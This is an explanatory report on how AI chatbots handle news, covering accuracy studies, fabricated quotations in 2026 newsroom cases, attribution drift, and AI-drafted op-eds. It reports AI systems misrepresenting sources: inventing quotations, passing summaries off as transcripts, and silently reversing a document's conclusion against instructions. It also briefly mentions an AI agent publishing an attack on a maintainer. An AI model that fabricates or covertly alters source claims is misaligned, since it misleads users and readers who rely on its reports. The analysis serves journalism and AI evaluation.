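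### How the broadcasters rated whole answers

EBU worked with 22 public broadcasters from 18 countries, which tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in 14 languages. Between May 24 and June 10, 2025, each broadcaster put the same 30 questions to the free versions. The questions came from real searches, such as "Who is the Pope?" and "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?", and some broadcasters added their own. In total, 271 journalists rated 3,062 answers without knowing which chatbot had produced them. The main results cover the 2,709 answers to the shared questions. The journalists rated each answer on five criteria:

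- accuracy, including the wording of quotations and the names of the speakers;
- sourcing, meaning whether the sources provided support the claims;
- the separation of opinion from fact;
- editorialising, where an answer adds a judgement that the broadcaster it cites did not make;
- context, meaning whether a reader who is not an expert gets enough to understand the answer.

Reviewers could report no issues, some issues or significant issues. For accuracy, "significant" meant errors that could materially mislead a reader. Forty-five percent of the answers had at least one significant issue, and 81 percent had at least one issue of any severity. Thirty-one percent had significant issues with sourcing, 20 percent with accuracy and 14 percent with context.

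The 45 percent therefore counts answers with any significant issue, not only false ones. An answer could fail on sourcing because it provided no link, as 42 percent of Gemini's did. Gemini had significant sourcing problems in 72 percent of its answers, compared with 24 percent for ChatGPT and 15 percent each for Copilot and Perplexity. According to the published counts, Gemini produced 57 percent of all significant sourcing problems. About 34 percent of the other three chatbots' answers had a significant issue of any kind.

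Despite its poor sourcing record, Gemini had the lowest rate of serious factual errors outside quotations, at 14 percent of answers, compared with 16 to 20 percent for the other chatbots. The test itself may partly explain the poor sourcing, because each question began with a request such as "Use NPR sources where possible", and Gemini often responded by naming the broadcaster as its source without linking to any of its articles. Across all four chatbots, 17 percent of answers had serious factual errors outside quotations, which is the closest the study comes to a rate for invented or mistaken facts.

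The broadcasters had an interest in the outcome. They were judging products that compete for their audience, partly on how those products handled the broadcasters' own reporting, and the EBU has used the findings to call for regulation. The study also included no ratings of human-written answers, so there is no way to tell how well a newsroom would have done on the same scale.

Other features of the study probably made the chatbots look better. Many broadcasters normally block AI companies from their sites but lifted the blocks for the test. The broadcasters had to choose the questions well in advance, which left out most developing stories. Project teams at each broadcaster also checked every significant issue for evidence, which removes unfair ratings more readily than it finds missed errors. Bias in the ratings is a bigger worry for context and editorialising, which depend on a journalist's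 judgement, than for plain facts. Any rater would mark ChatGPT wrong for naming Olaf Scholz as Germany's chancellor after he had left office.

Among chatbot answers about the death toll of the Myanmar earthquake, 47 percent had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9 percent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The reported death toll had changed repeatedly, and chatbots often combined reports from different dates.

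### How chatbots did on the day's news

Each day from February 9 to 22, 2026, Suzgun and colleagues collected articles from six BBC services, in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and had Gemini 3 Flash write 25 questions for each service. Every question had five options and asked for a detail such as a figure, a name or a place. Gemini 3 Flash scored highest, answering 95.6 percent correctly, followed by Grok 4 (95.0), Gemini 3 Pro (93.7), Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4), GPT-5 (85.0) and the older GPT-4o mini (69.0). Gemini 3 Flash had also written the questions, so its lead of less than one point over Grok 4 is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

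Questions are easier when they come with answer options. On April 6, 2026, the researchers gave the chatbots a new set of questions both with and without options. Without them, average accuracy fell from 86.9 percent to about 71 percent. Every chatbot lost between 11 and 22 percentage points, and their ranking stayed the same. This check covered only one day, and AI judges graded the answers given without options, although all three judges agreed on 805 of 850.

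The two studies measured different things:

| | EBU and BBC | Suzgun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Date of answers | May–June 2025 | February 2026 |
| Chatbots | Free versions of four | Six, with web search |
| Questions | 30 common news questions, plus local ones | 2,100 on details in same-day BBC reports |
| What was scored | A whole written answer | One fact, chosen from five options |
| Who scored it | Journalists | Software, using an answer key |
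| What counted as failure | Any significant issue, including missing sources or context | A wrong or unreadable choice |
| Main result | 45% had a significant issue | 88.1% correct on average |

The figures of 45 percent with problems and 12 percent wrong do not show a fall in errors. A long answer gives a chatbot many chances to make a mistake. If a chatbot has a 97.8 percent chance of getting each fact right, independently of the others, about 20 percent of its ten-fact answers will contain an error. A multiple-choice test also cannot detect a false detail that a chatbot adds to an otherwise correct reply.

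Better evidence of progress comes from the BBC, which rated answers from the same four chatbots twice, first from December 2024 and then from May and June 2025. The share with a significant issue fell from 51 percent of 362 answers to 37 percent of 237, a drop too large to be chance. The share with significant accuracy problems fell from 31 to 25 percent, which could be chance. The comparison may understate how much the products improved, because the second round used free versions while the first used paid versions of three of the four. It may also overstate the improvement, because the second round's questions included fewer developing stories.

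Scores on tests of single facts have also improved, over a longer period. Suzgun and colleagues report that the best systems combining a model with retrieval scored about 60 percent in 2022 on RealTimeQA, a test based on weekly news quizzes, and in the low 80s by 2024. The best chatbots in their study reached about 95 percent in February 2026. The two tests used different questions, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

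Newer models have since replaced many of those tested, and the NPR test of August 2026 covers only propaganda. When the study came out in October 2025, EBU (2025) announced that its members were looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis, but no second international round appears to have followed. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026), published in July, still gives the 45 percent figure, which describes the free chatbots available in May and June 2025.

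## How invented quotations get into print

Readers expect the words inside quotation marks to be the speaker's own, so a quotation can be wrong even when it would be a faithful paraphrase. When a reporter asks a language model to pick out a speech's best lines, the model writes likely words, which are often the real ones. Current models can copy long passages exactly, but they can also slip into rephrasing without any sign of it in the text. If a model got each word right 99.5 percent of the time, independently of the others, it would reproduce a 40-word quotation without an error only about 82 percent of the time.

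### From summary to quotation

An invented quotation usually reaches print like this:

1. Someone gives a speech or publishes a post or a report.
2. A reporter asks a model to find, extract or summarise what the person said.
3. The reporter copies the output into notes.
4. The reporter writes the article from the notes without going back to the source.
5. The outlet publishes it.

A paraphrase can be put in quotation marks in the model's output, in the notes or in the draft. Four cases from 2026 differ in where this happened.

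At the technology site Ars Technica, the mix-up happened when a model's output went into a reporter's notes. On February 13 the site ran a story about Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain a plotting library for the programming language Python. Shambaugh had rejected a code change from an account apparently run by an AI agent, a program that uses a model to act online, and the account had then published an attack on him. Benj Edwards, who co-wrote the story, wanted verbatim passages from Shambaugh's blog post for his outline. According to his statement, which Tobitt reproduces, he first tried an experimental extraction tool, but it would not process the post because the text described harassment. He pasted the text into ChatGPT to find out why, and a paraphrase ended up in his notes, which he took for Shambaugh's own words.

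Edwards said that he had been ill and rushing, and that people had written the article's text, according to 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article*. One sentence the article attributed to Shambaugh, that the "boundary between human intent and machine output will grow harder to trace", does not appear in his blog. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh guessed that a chatbot had invented the quotations because his site blocks AI programs from reading it. If Edwards's account is right, ChatGPT had the full text, but the error still occurred.

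In the *New York Times* case, the model presented its own summary as a transcript. The paper's Canada bureau chief was writing about Prime Minister Mark Carney's new majority and used an AI tool to find recent remarks by Pierre Poilievre, the Conservative leader. A spokesperson told Cyca (2026, *The New York Times Got Caught Using AI Hallucinations in Its Reporting*) that the tool had returned links to a video of a speech "as well as purported transcribed quotes". The bureau chief could have checked the quotes by watching the video.

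Peter Vandermeersch, a former editor-in-chief of the Dutch newspaper NRC, published invented quotations in a newsletter about journalism that he wrote as a fellow of the publisher Mediahuis. He had worked from AI-generated summaries of long reports. He said he should have presented the words as paraphrases, which suggests that he added the quotation marks himself. But he also said that language models "produce irresistible quotes", as quoted in *Senior European journalist suspended for publishing AI-generated quotes* (Desmarais, 2026). Some of the quotations had no source text to paraphrase. When he wrote about an issue of the *Columbia Journalism Review* on the future of journalism, he quoted eight people who appeared nowhere in it, according to CJR's *Did I Really Say That?* (2026).

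The Danish newspaper *Berlingske* published invented quotations in an article about a report by the country's economic council, which compared the cost of purifying drinking water with that of banning pesticides. According to Tobitt, someone used an AI tool to summarise expert quotations from an earlier *Berlingske* article, but the tool never received that article and made up its results. The published text quoted three professors. B.T.'s *Berlingske-ansat vender tilbage til arbejde efter opdigtede citater* (2026) reports that the newspaper *Information* could not find two of them. The third was a real researcher, but he worked at a different university from the one named and had never spoken to *Berlingske*.

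### Discovery and consequences

| Case | Who found the error | How long it stood | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ars Technica | Shambaugh, the person misquoted | Probably hours | Retraction, apology, dismissal of Edwards |
| *New York Times* | A reader | 17 days | Correction and editors' note |
| Vandermeersch | A journalist at NRC | Up to about five months | Suspension from his fellowship |
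| *Berlingske* | A journalist at *Information* | Less than four weeks | Seven paragraphs removed, two quotations corrected, reporter suspended and later reinstated |

Accounts differ on when Ars Technica removed its story. 404 Media reported that it disappeared the same day, while TheWrap's *Ars Technica Fires Reporter Over AI-Generated Quotes* puts the removal two days later, when the site published its *Editor’s Note* (2026). A commenter on Shambaugh's blog copied a message from that Friday afternoon in which an Ars Technica staff member said the site had already pulled the story. The site later dismissed Edwards, as Futurism's *Drawing Lines* reports, and tightened its rules on using AI for material attributed to named sources.

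The *Times* could have acted sooner. A reader named Iris looked up Poilievre's March speeches and could not find the quotation, so the day after publication she asked the reporter on the social network Bluesky where it came from. The *Times* corrected the article on May 1. Its spokesperson said the delay occurred because the reporter did not use Bluesky regularly. Pixel Envy's *The New York Times Published an A.I.-Fabricated Quote Attributed to Pierre Poilievre* reports that the false quotation also appeared in print, on page A7. Afterwards the paper emailed its freelancers what it called a periodic reminder of its AI policy, although the reporter in this case was on staff. Pugliese reproduces the reminder in *NYT just sent a memo to all freelancers on use of A.I*.

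NRC, which belongs to Mediahuis, investigated its former editor, Vandermeersch. NRC journalist Menno van den Bos found quotations he could not verify in 15 of 53 posts by Vandermeersch, and seven of the people quoted confirmed that they had never made the statements. *Former NRC editor suspended for using AI quotes which are fake* (DutchNews, 2026) dates the posts from October 2025 onwards, so the oldest could have been online for about five months by March 2026. Vandermeersch had noticed invented quotations in two articles late in 2025 but did not correct them.

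*Berlingske* hired an outside consultant to review everything the suspended reporter had published since January. The consultant found no other errors caused by breaches of the AI rules, only small unrelated mistakes in four articles, and the reporter was allowed back in June. Editor-in-chief Tom Jensen told the paper that denying the damage to its credibility would be self-deception (Aarli-Grøndalen, 2026, *Berlingske-journalist suspendert etter funn av oppdiktede sitater*).

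In all four cases, someone outside the publication exposed the error. The known cases are therefore mostly those in which somebody happened to look up a quotation, and they don't show how common undetected ones are. New cases keep appearing. In November 2026, Journalisten's *Norsk tidning fälls för AI-genererat citat* reported that Norway's press ethics body had ruled against the newspaper *Nettavisen* for attributing a quotation invented by an AI tool to a former head of an environmental organisation.

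### What changed in the Poilievre quotation

Poilievre was responding to members of Parliament who had left his party for Carney's Liberals. The corrected article differs from the original in what he proposed and whom he attacked:

| | False wording | Real wording |
|---|---|---|
| Whom he means | "these turncoats" | any "member of Parliament" who "switches parties" |
| What he wants | they "should resign their seats tonight" | "constituents should be able to petition to throw them out" |
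| Whom he attacks | defectors who may lack "any shred of integrity" | "dirty backroom Liberal deals by Mark Carney" |
| How he frames it | a direct demand | "My personal opinion is" |

In the invented quotation, Poilievre calls on particular politicians to give up their seats at once and run again, which they could do without any change in the rules. In the real one, he wants voters to have the power to remove members who switch parties. Readers of the original article would have learned of a demand for resignations and missed a proposal about how Parliament should work. The real wording is no gentler, but its anger is directed at Carney's deals. In both versions, Poilievre condemns switching parties and wants voters to have the last word, which may be why the invented one sounded right.

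The comparison is limited because the real passage may not be the one that the model summarised. The *Times* had attributed the false words to a March speech but replaced them with words from an April speech. In the editors' note, as Willison (2026) quotes it, the *Times* says only that Poilievre did not call the defectors turncoats "in that speech", so he may have used the word elsewhere.

### Matching the words

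The simplest check is to search the source for each quotation. A reporter can do this with a search box, and a short program can do it for a whole article:

1. Take every passage between quotation marks, splitting it wherever the writer has inserted an ellipsis or a phrase such as "she said".
2. Obtain the speech, post or report independently of the model.
3. Disregard differences in spacing, capital letters and the style of quotation marks.
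4. Search the source for each passage as one unbroken string, and return any passage without a match to the reporter.

The second step is essential because Poilievre's invented words would have matched the tool's supposed transcript, and only checking the video could have exposed them. Somebody also has to listen to recordings, because transcription software makes mistakes too. Cyca uses such software to find the right place in an interview, then transcribes the passage by hand.

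A near match between a quotation and its source is not good enough. *Berlingske* also misquoted the economic council's report itself, as saying that purification must become very cheap before it is preferable to a ban. The quotation left out the phrase "despite uncertainty about both estimates". In the Danish, all 19 words of the false quotation appear in the real sentence in the same order, the last 18 without a break. A program that accepted 90 percent agreement would have passed the quotation, but an exact search would have found no match because of the missing phrase.

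But an exact match shows only that the words occur somewhere in the document. If *Berlingske* had begun the quotation one word later, every word would have matched, but the quotation would still have left out the uncertainty. A search can also return words without their context. Shambaugh reproduced one of Ars Technica's invented sentences on his blog to disown it, so a search of the blog now finds that sentence under his name.

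Matching also misses a real sentence attributed to the wrong person, unless someone checks who was speaking. Futurism's *Amateur Hour* describes a book by Steven Rosenbaum about AI and truth that contained both fake and misattributed quotations. Rosenbaum traced them to his use of ChatGPT and Claude. Translated quotations cannot match the original wording, even when they are accurate. In both cases, a person has to read the surrounding passage and compare its meaning with the article's.

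### Blaming the chatbot

The newspapers have treated these cases mainly as failures of verification. The *Times* wrote that its reporter "should have checked the accuracy of what the A.I. tool returned", and Jensen said that *Berlingske* requires a journalist to work through whatever its AI tools produce. This view is reasonable, since reporters misquoted people long before chatbots existed, and checking the sources would have exposed the invented quotations in all four cases.

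Cyca accepts that journalists mishear people and make mistakes in a hurry, but considers copying quotations from a model "a different category of error". She compares it to the work of Jayson Blair, who left the *Times* in 2003 after inventing details in his reporting. The comparison is unfair to Edwards's motives, since he says he believed the words were real, and nothing published suggests that the *Times* reporter knew otherwise. It works better for methods, because a reporter who copies a model's version of a speech may know nothing else about the speech, unlike one who listened and misheard.

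Fintan O'Toole, writing about Vandermeersch in The Irish Times' *Once one of the most influential people in Irish media* (2026), similarly calls an AI-generated article phoney even if it happens to be accurate, because the journalist does not know whether it is true. This objection is much weaker once a reporter has checked every quotation and claim against the sources, though by then the tool may have saved little time.

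CJR's essay, from Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, argues that there is little accountability in blaming a chatbot. Its writer was among the people Vandermeersch misquoted, and objects to his explanation that he "fell into the trap of hallucinations". An invented quotation also makes work for the person misquoted, who has to show that they never said it. The writer had to search for the source of an invented remark about "immersive knowledge", and Google's AI summary pointed to someone else's speech.

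The essay also blames publishers for trusting technology companies' offers of help, and cites O'Toole's suspicion that executives want AI in newsrooms to cut jobs. Neither writer shows that cost-cutting led to Vandermeersch's errors. His case better supports the argument about personal accountability. The model's tendency to invent may explain how false quotations got into his summaries, but it can't explain why he left two articles uncorrected after finding the quotations in them.

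## How reported opinions lose their owners

In attribution drift, a claim made by a named person becomes a statement in the article's own voice, often with little change in wording. A search for quotations can't catch this if the claim has no quotation marks around it. The example below follows a remark by a fictional senator, Harlow, through three summaries, each based on the one before.

| Stage | Text | What it leaves out |
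|---|---|---|
| Remark at a hearing | "I believe this app is probably letting a foreign government track our children." | |
| First summary | Senator Harlow said the app lets a foreign government track children. | "I believe" and "probably" |
| Second summary | The app is seen as letting a foreign government track children. | Who sees it that way |
| Third summary | The app lets a foreign government track children. | Any sign that this is someone's view |

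Each version is a plausible shortening of the one above it, so an editor who compares only neighbouring versions may see nothing wrong. A reporter can confirm the first version by watching the hearing to check that Harlow made the remark, but confirming the last would mean investigating the app. Readers of the last version also don't know the claim was Harlow's, so they couldn't discount it if, for instance, Harlow had sponsored a bill to ban the app. Even if the app does track children, the last version is unfaithful because its only source was one senator's belief.

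### Questions about TikTok

Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, found this error when they gave three AI tools a task like an investigative reporter's. They collected 300 documents on the attempts to ban TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and 5 academic papers. They asked five questions of ChatGPT, Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, a Google tool that retrieves passages and cites them in its answers. The questions ranged from a broad request for the main arguments for a ban to a narrow one for the arguments in a single Supreme Court case, with page numbers for the testimony. They repeated the questions with 10, 100 and, where the tool allowed it, all 300 documents.

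Of the 40 answers, 12 contained at least one hallucination. The rate was 40 percent for both ChatGPT and Gemini and 13 percent for NotebookLM. Most of the errors were descriptions that the documents did not support, such as a remark that an article was "written for a general audience", or claims repeated without attribution. In one answer, a senator's opinion from a hearing became an uncontested statement about TikTok's dangers. Some answers hedged with a phrase like "is seen as" but did not identify who held the view. Few of the errors were invented names or numbers.

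Hagar and colleagues' conclusion that the models invent interpretations and not facts is too strong. Several of the hallucinations they found contained fabricated quotations. In another answer, ChatGPT presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, which the document it cited did not mention. The paper also gives no separate count for attribution drift, so it shows that the error occurs but not how often.

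The paper is inconsistent about how many answers came from each tool. The methods section lists 10 answers from ChatGPT and 15 from Gemini, because ChatGPT could not take all 300 documents, but the results section reverses these numbers. Other figures in the paper fit the methods section. Five hallucinations made up 14 percent of the total, so there were about 36. Faulty answers averaged 4 hallucinations for Gemini, 3 for NotebookLM and 1.5 for ChatGPT. These averages give a total of 36 if Gemini had six faulty answers and ChatGPT four, but only 31 if those counts are reversed. Either way, 40 percent of each of these two tools' answers were faulty.

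The comparison between tools is weak for other reasons. NotebookLM's 13 percent is 2 answers out of 15, so its true rate could be from about 4 to 38 percent, and its lead over the other two could be due to chance. One researcher also annotated every answer alone. That matters more here than in a check of names and dates, because careful readers can disagree about whether a document supports a description of it.

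### Why the source disappears

A writer shortening a text can cut a phrase like "according to Harlow" without changing what the sentence is about. Experiments on AI memory systems, which condense conversations into short notes for later use, suggest that models often drop such phrases. *FACTWASH* (Kwon, 2026) uses the term "factwashing" for a rewrite that keeps a claim but omits who said it, how sure they were or when it held. In that study, 55 percent of stored notes from conversational hearsay had lost this information, compared with 7 percent of those from business email.

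In a follow-up experiment, Kwon (2026), in *Explicit, Not Longer*, wrote 60 claims in two ways. One version put the source and the degree of certainty in parentheses after the claim, and the other put the same information in labelled fields. Two Claude models then had to condense the notes under tight word limits. The labelled version kept the information about 15 percentage points more often with both models. When Claude Haiku 4.5 had to fit eight notes into 25 words, the results were:

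| How the source and certainty appeared | Kept | Claim stored as plain fact | Claim dropped entirely |
|---|---|---|---|
| In parentheses | 21% | 28% | 52% |
| In labelled fields | 44% | 11% | 45% |

Making the parenthesis longer did not help, so the models were not simply keeping whatever took up more space. The notes were artificial and the limits far tighter than in a news summary, so the percentages are weak evidence about journalism. But the experiment suggests that anyone who uses a model to take notes could take the simple precaution of asking for the claim, the speaker, the speaker's certainty and the date as separate entries.

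Models leave out some authors' names more often than others. In *Attribution Bias in Large Language Models*, Berman, Chang and colleagues (2026) gave 11 models quotations and asked for a one-sentence summary of the context in which each was written. The models often left out the author, even when the input included the name. All 11 omitted white authors, and white men in particular, less often than others, although the researchers had matched the groups for fame. Leaving out the name was not always a mistake, because the researchers hadn't asked for it and allowed only one sentence. But the one-sentence limit applied to every author, so it can't explain the difference between groups.

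### When a model changes the claim

In attribution drift, a model repeats a claim without saying whose it is. In the opposite error, the model names the source correctly but changes the claim because it conflicts with what the model learned in training. Llama 4 Scout did this in an earlier example when it replaced the false date of a battle in its data with the true one. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (Zahraei, Singh and colleagues, 2026) studied this error with 940 pairs of documents that differ only in their central claim. For example, one document might report that the Earth orbits the Sun and the other that the Sun orbits the Earth. The documents average 264 words, and each presents its claim as the conclusion of a large multi-institution study.

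The researchers asked 22 versions of language models to summarise each document in one sentence. Another model judged whether the summary was faithful, and on a sample of 100 its verdicts all matched the majority of five human annotators. A summary counted as faithful if it reported the claim unchanged, even if it added a clearly separate note that the claim was wrong. The main measure is

FaithGap = faithfulness rate on claims the model accepts − faithfulness rate on claims it rejects.

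Claude Sonnet 4.6 was faithful to 99.0 percent of the documents whose claims it accepted and 66.7 percent of those whose claims it rejected. Its FaithGap, the difference between these figures, is 32.3 percentage points, or about 304 of the 940 documents. This was the largest gap in the test that used a direct request for a summary. The smallest was 3.8 points, for an early version of the open model Tulu 3 that was trained without safety data. Larger models in the same family usually had larger gaps. Llama 3.1, for example, had a gap of 7.2 points at 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and 26.1 at 70 billion.

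A large gap doesn't necessarily mean that readers will come away with false beliefs. The effect depends on what the model does instead of reporting the claim. The table covers the 386 documents with false health or science claims or prejudiced claims about social groups:

| Model | Faithful | Refused | Silently reversed | Changed in other ways |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 70B before preference training | 90.9% | 0% | 6.2% | 2.9% |
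| Tulu 3 70B after preference training | 36.3% | 0% | 46.9% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 60.3% | 1.3% | 14.5% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 42.0% | 46.6% | 1.3% | 10.1% |

If a model refuses to summarize a document, readers know they have no summary. If it hedges, for instance by changing "confirmed" to "claims", they can see that someone doubts the claim, but not who or why. If it silently reverses the document's conclusion, they get no warning. One document concluded that people with mental illness are inherently dangerous to others. GPT-4o wrote that the researchers had found "no empirical evidence" for this, although the prompt had told it to report only what the document stated. A reader would credit the study with the opposite of its conclusion. By this measure, GPT-4o is more misleading than Claude Sonnet 4.6, even though GPT-4o's overall gap is smaller, at 20.5 points.

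### What preference training adds

The gap grew most during preference training, in which developers show a model pairs of answers and adjust it to favour the one marked as better. The gap rose from 4.2 points to 31.2 in the larger version of Tulu 3, and from 6.3 to 26.1 in the smaller. It roughly doubled in two sizes of OLMo 3, another open model. In Tulu 3, this training increased silent reversals much more than hedging, so the changes also became harder to notice.

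Zahraei and colleagues suggest that this happens because the training pairs mark faithful summaries of harmful claims as the worse answer, which would teach a model to avoid such claims even when asked only to report them. To test part of this explanation, they trained their own model with and without safety data. Without it, the gap on harmful claims fell from 40.4 to 32.9 points, so safety data explains some of the problem, but the gap on facts and mathematics rose from 20.8 to 25.0. They also tested Tulu 3's reward model, a program that rates answers for use in training. It scored the faithful answer higher in 79 percent of pairs about harmful claims, compared with 97 percent on contested questions. The reward model therefore does not generally favour rewriting, but it favours faithful answers least on the claims that models rewrite most.

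The researchers also repeated the preference training with pairs that marked the faithful summary as better, which cut the gap from 21.6 to 10.7 points. They did not test whether the retrained model had become less safe or less capable in other ways.

### How much of this would reach a newspaper

The test counts some ordinary journalism as failure. Its instructions to the judge list "claims" and "according to the document" as signs of hedging when they weaken something the source presents as confirmed. A reporter would often use such phrases deliberately, because one study's conclusion is not yet an established fact. If every hedged summary counted as faithful, GPT-4o's gap would fall from 20.5 to about 15 points, so most of the gap comes from other changes.

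The documents were also unusually forceful, since they presented falsehoods as the findings of major studies. When Zahraei and colleagues used 328 real Reddit posts containing health misinformation, seven models summarized 37 to 46 percent of them unfaithfully with a direct prompt. Most of the unfaithful summaries were hedged. Only two of the 4,592 responses to the direct prompt and a second prompt that asked for reasoning first were silent reversals. A journalist would normally write that an anonymous poster "claims" to have found a cure, so the failure rate for news would be lower. The results suggest that silent reversals are rare when the source is informal and asserts its claim less firmly.

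The 306 pairs on contested political, moral, historical and scientific questions gave the most reassuring result for political reporting. One document concluded that immigration lowers wages for native-born workers, and another that sex education should teach only abstinence. With a direct prompt, every model reported at least 86.6 percent of these claims faithfully, and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3 reported over 97 percent. The FaithGap was between −3.9 and 2.6 points. The test therefore provides no evidence that models routinely rewrite political opinions to suit their own leanings. The researchers chose which side of each question counted as the one a model accepts, and that choice is often debatable, but faithfulness was high on both sides whichever way they are labelled.

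However, when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning before the summary, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reported only about 31 percent of the contested claims faithfully, mostly because it treated the documents as fictional or fabricated. Politicians also make the kinds of statements that models did change, such as false claims about vaccines or insults to a social group. In those cases the exact claim may be the news, and a reporter who receives a softened or reversed summary may not realise that there is a story.

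### From one study to everyone

Scientific findings can lose their limits as well as their source. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original abstracts or articles. They looked for three changes that make a conclusion broader:

| Change | Original | Model's summary |
|---|---|---|
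| From a limited finding to a general one | Two doses of the drug dulaglutide beat placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes | "an effective and safe treatment option" for them |
| From past to present tense | Caffeinated coffee "did not result in significantly more" early heartbeats | Coffee "does not significantly increase" them |
| From description to advice | Results "supporting the use of the Mediterranean diet" | The diet "should be considered" |

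In the first example, the summary leaves out the dose, the duration and the comparison with placebo, and adds that the drug is safe.

Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained at least one broad conclusion, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries, an increase of 45 percentage points. Across different prompts, the increase ranged from 26 to 73 points for ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B. The Claude models' summaries did not differ significantly from the originals.

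Human writers also exaggerate research, so the researchers compared the models with experts who had summarised the same 100 medical articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts'. Odds are the share of summaries with a broad conclusion divided by the share without one, so this doesn't mean that five times as many summaries had one. If 25 percent of the experts' summaries contained a broad conclusion, about 62 percent of the models' would. The experts were writing for other doctors, and a university press office might have drawn broad conclusions at least as often as the models.

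Telling the models to avoid inaccuracies, the most obvious remedy, roughly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion compared with simply asking for a summary. DeepSeek's excess rose from 26 to 67 points, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 11 to 4. The researchers don't know why.

The figures count changes in wording that broaden a claim, even when the evidence justifies the broader claim. Changing "was frequent" to "is common" counts as a failure, though few readers would object to it. Leaving out the dose and duration, as the dulaglutide summary did, is more serious because it could change what a patient expects from the drug. The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and newer ones have since replaced them.

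Narrower wording doesn't always make a finding less believable. In *Generics in science communication* (2026), Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate scientific conclusions on five-point scales. In the combined ratings, past-tense conclusions scored about a third of a point lower than unqualified ones on how widely they seemed to apply, but very slightly higher on credibility. Conclusions with "might" or "the study suggests" scored about a seventh of a point lower on credibility than unqualified ones.

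In the same study, people and chatbots chose how best to report that a treatment had worked. Sixty-four percent of people chose "this study suggests", and only 6 percent chose the bare statement that the treatment is effective. ChatGPT-5 chose the bare statement in 52 percent of its responses, often on the grounds that it was clearer for non-experts. DeepSeek, like the people, most often chose to mention the study. The bare statement is easier to read, but it leaves out that the evidence comes from a single study, which readers need to know before acting on it.

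### Corrections that readers can see

A faithful report of a false claim can spread it, so a news article often needs a correction. Suppose that Senator Harlow says Covid vaccines permanently alter human DNA. A newspaper could handle this in three ways:

- It could report that Harlow said vaccines alter DNA, and leave it there. The report is faithful, but some readers may believe the claim.
- It could report that Harlow said vaccines do not alter DNA. Readers get the science right but the senator wrong, and voters never learn about her mistake.
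- It could report what Harlow said, then add in its own voice that vaccines do not alter DNA, and give the evidence.

The third version serves readers best because it keeps two statements separate. Harlow is responsible for the claim and the newspaper for the correction. If the correction is wrong, she can challenge it, which she could hardly do if the newspaper had silently changed her words. The correction also includes evidence, which makes it more useful than the word "claims", which signals doubt without giving a reason.

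This treatment suits checkable factual claims. If Harlow says that a tax is unfair, saying in the article's own voice that it is fair would add a second opinion rather than correct an error. The article should attribute that view to a named person or leave it to a piece labelled as opinion. The EBU's reviewers rated chatbots on a similar point, whether their answers kept opinion separate from fact. A silent correction does a different kind of damage in a column because it changes the author's own argument.

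The reader's request matters too. Zahraei and colleagues distinguish a request to summarise a document from a question such as whether to drink bleach. The question calls for a direct warning, whatever a document may say. A summary can be both faithful and honest if the model reports the document's claim and adds a separate note. Gemma 3 27B did this for 24 percent of the documents with harmful claims.

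Instructions to stick to the source can remove these disclaimers. The researchers also tried a prompt that told models to report only what was in the document and to add no "knowledge, opinion, or judgment". It made most models more faithful, and GPT-4o improved by 17.5 points. But the smaller Gemma 3 12B had often reported prejudiced claims with a separate disclaimer, which the new prompt prohibited. The disclaimers disappeared, and the model's faithfulness on those claims fell from 86.9 to 60.6 percent.

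## Who is speaking when AI drafts opinion and analysis

Readers assume that the person named on a column holds the view it expresses, reached it by their own judgement and will defend it. They also come to expect a certain way of writing from a regular columnist. Authorial voice is this combination of style, judgement and argument, which readers recognise as one person's and for which that person is accountable.

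An investor who has a chatbot write up his opinion of the bond market still holds that opinion, but he may not have thought through every step of the argument and may struggle to defend a step the chatbot supplied. How serious this problem is depends largely on whether the chatbot drafted the column, condensed it or only polished it. Newspapers disagree about which of these uses they will accept.

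### Three columns from 2026

Most AI text on opinion pages comes from guest writers. In 2026, three newspaper publishers each had to decide how to handle a case at their own papers.

Cath Ellis is responsible for quality and integrity at Western Sydney University. Around the end of May, *The Sydney Morning Herald* and its sister paper *The Age* published her reply to an academic who had questioned the value of degrees now that so many students use AI. In it, she told students not to outsource their thinking. ACS's *Academic defends AI written article* reports that she had the idea on public transport and used Microsoft's Copilot to give it a coherent structure. Her university said she had also uploaded 40,000 words of her own material, which Copilot summarised to form the basis of early drafts. Ellis said she had written the column "with" AI, which she thought very different from having it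 written "by" AI.

In August the *Financial Times* published a column on American tariffs by Ricardo Hausmann, the Harvard economist. Readers complained in the comments that it looked AI-written. Three days after publication, the paper added a note saying that AI had condensed a longer draft before Hausmann submitted it. Mediaite's *Financial Times Slaps Disclaimer on Harvard Professor’s Anti-Trump Article* reproduces the note.

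Later that month the billionaire investor Stanley Druckenmiller published a *Wall Street Journal* op-ed criticising Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, whom some say he mentored, for intervening in the bond market. Asked about the wording, Druckenmiller said "of course I used AI" and compared it to using a calculator, according to NOTUS's *Billionaire Stanley Druckenmiller’s WSJ Op-Ed Criticizing Bessent Was Written With AI*. He denied that AI had written the whole piece and said he had rejected many of its suggestions.

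| | Ellis | Hausmann | Druckenmiller |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the author says they contributed | The idea and 40,000 words of earlier material | A longer draft | The message, and a choice among suggestions |
| Pangram's verdict | AI-generated | 79% AI | 100% AI |
| The paper's rule for contributors | AI may not write stories for publication | No AI in the writing process | No published rule |
| Outcome | Column removed | Note added | Column defended, no note |

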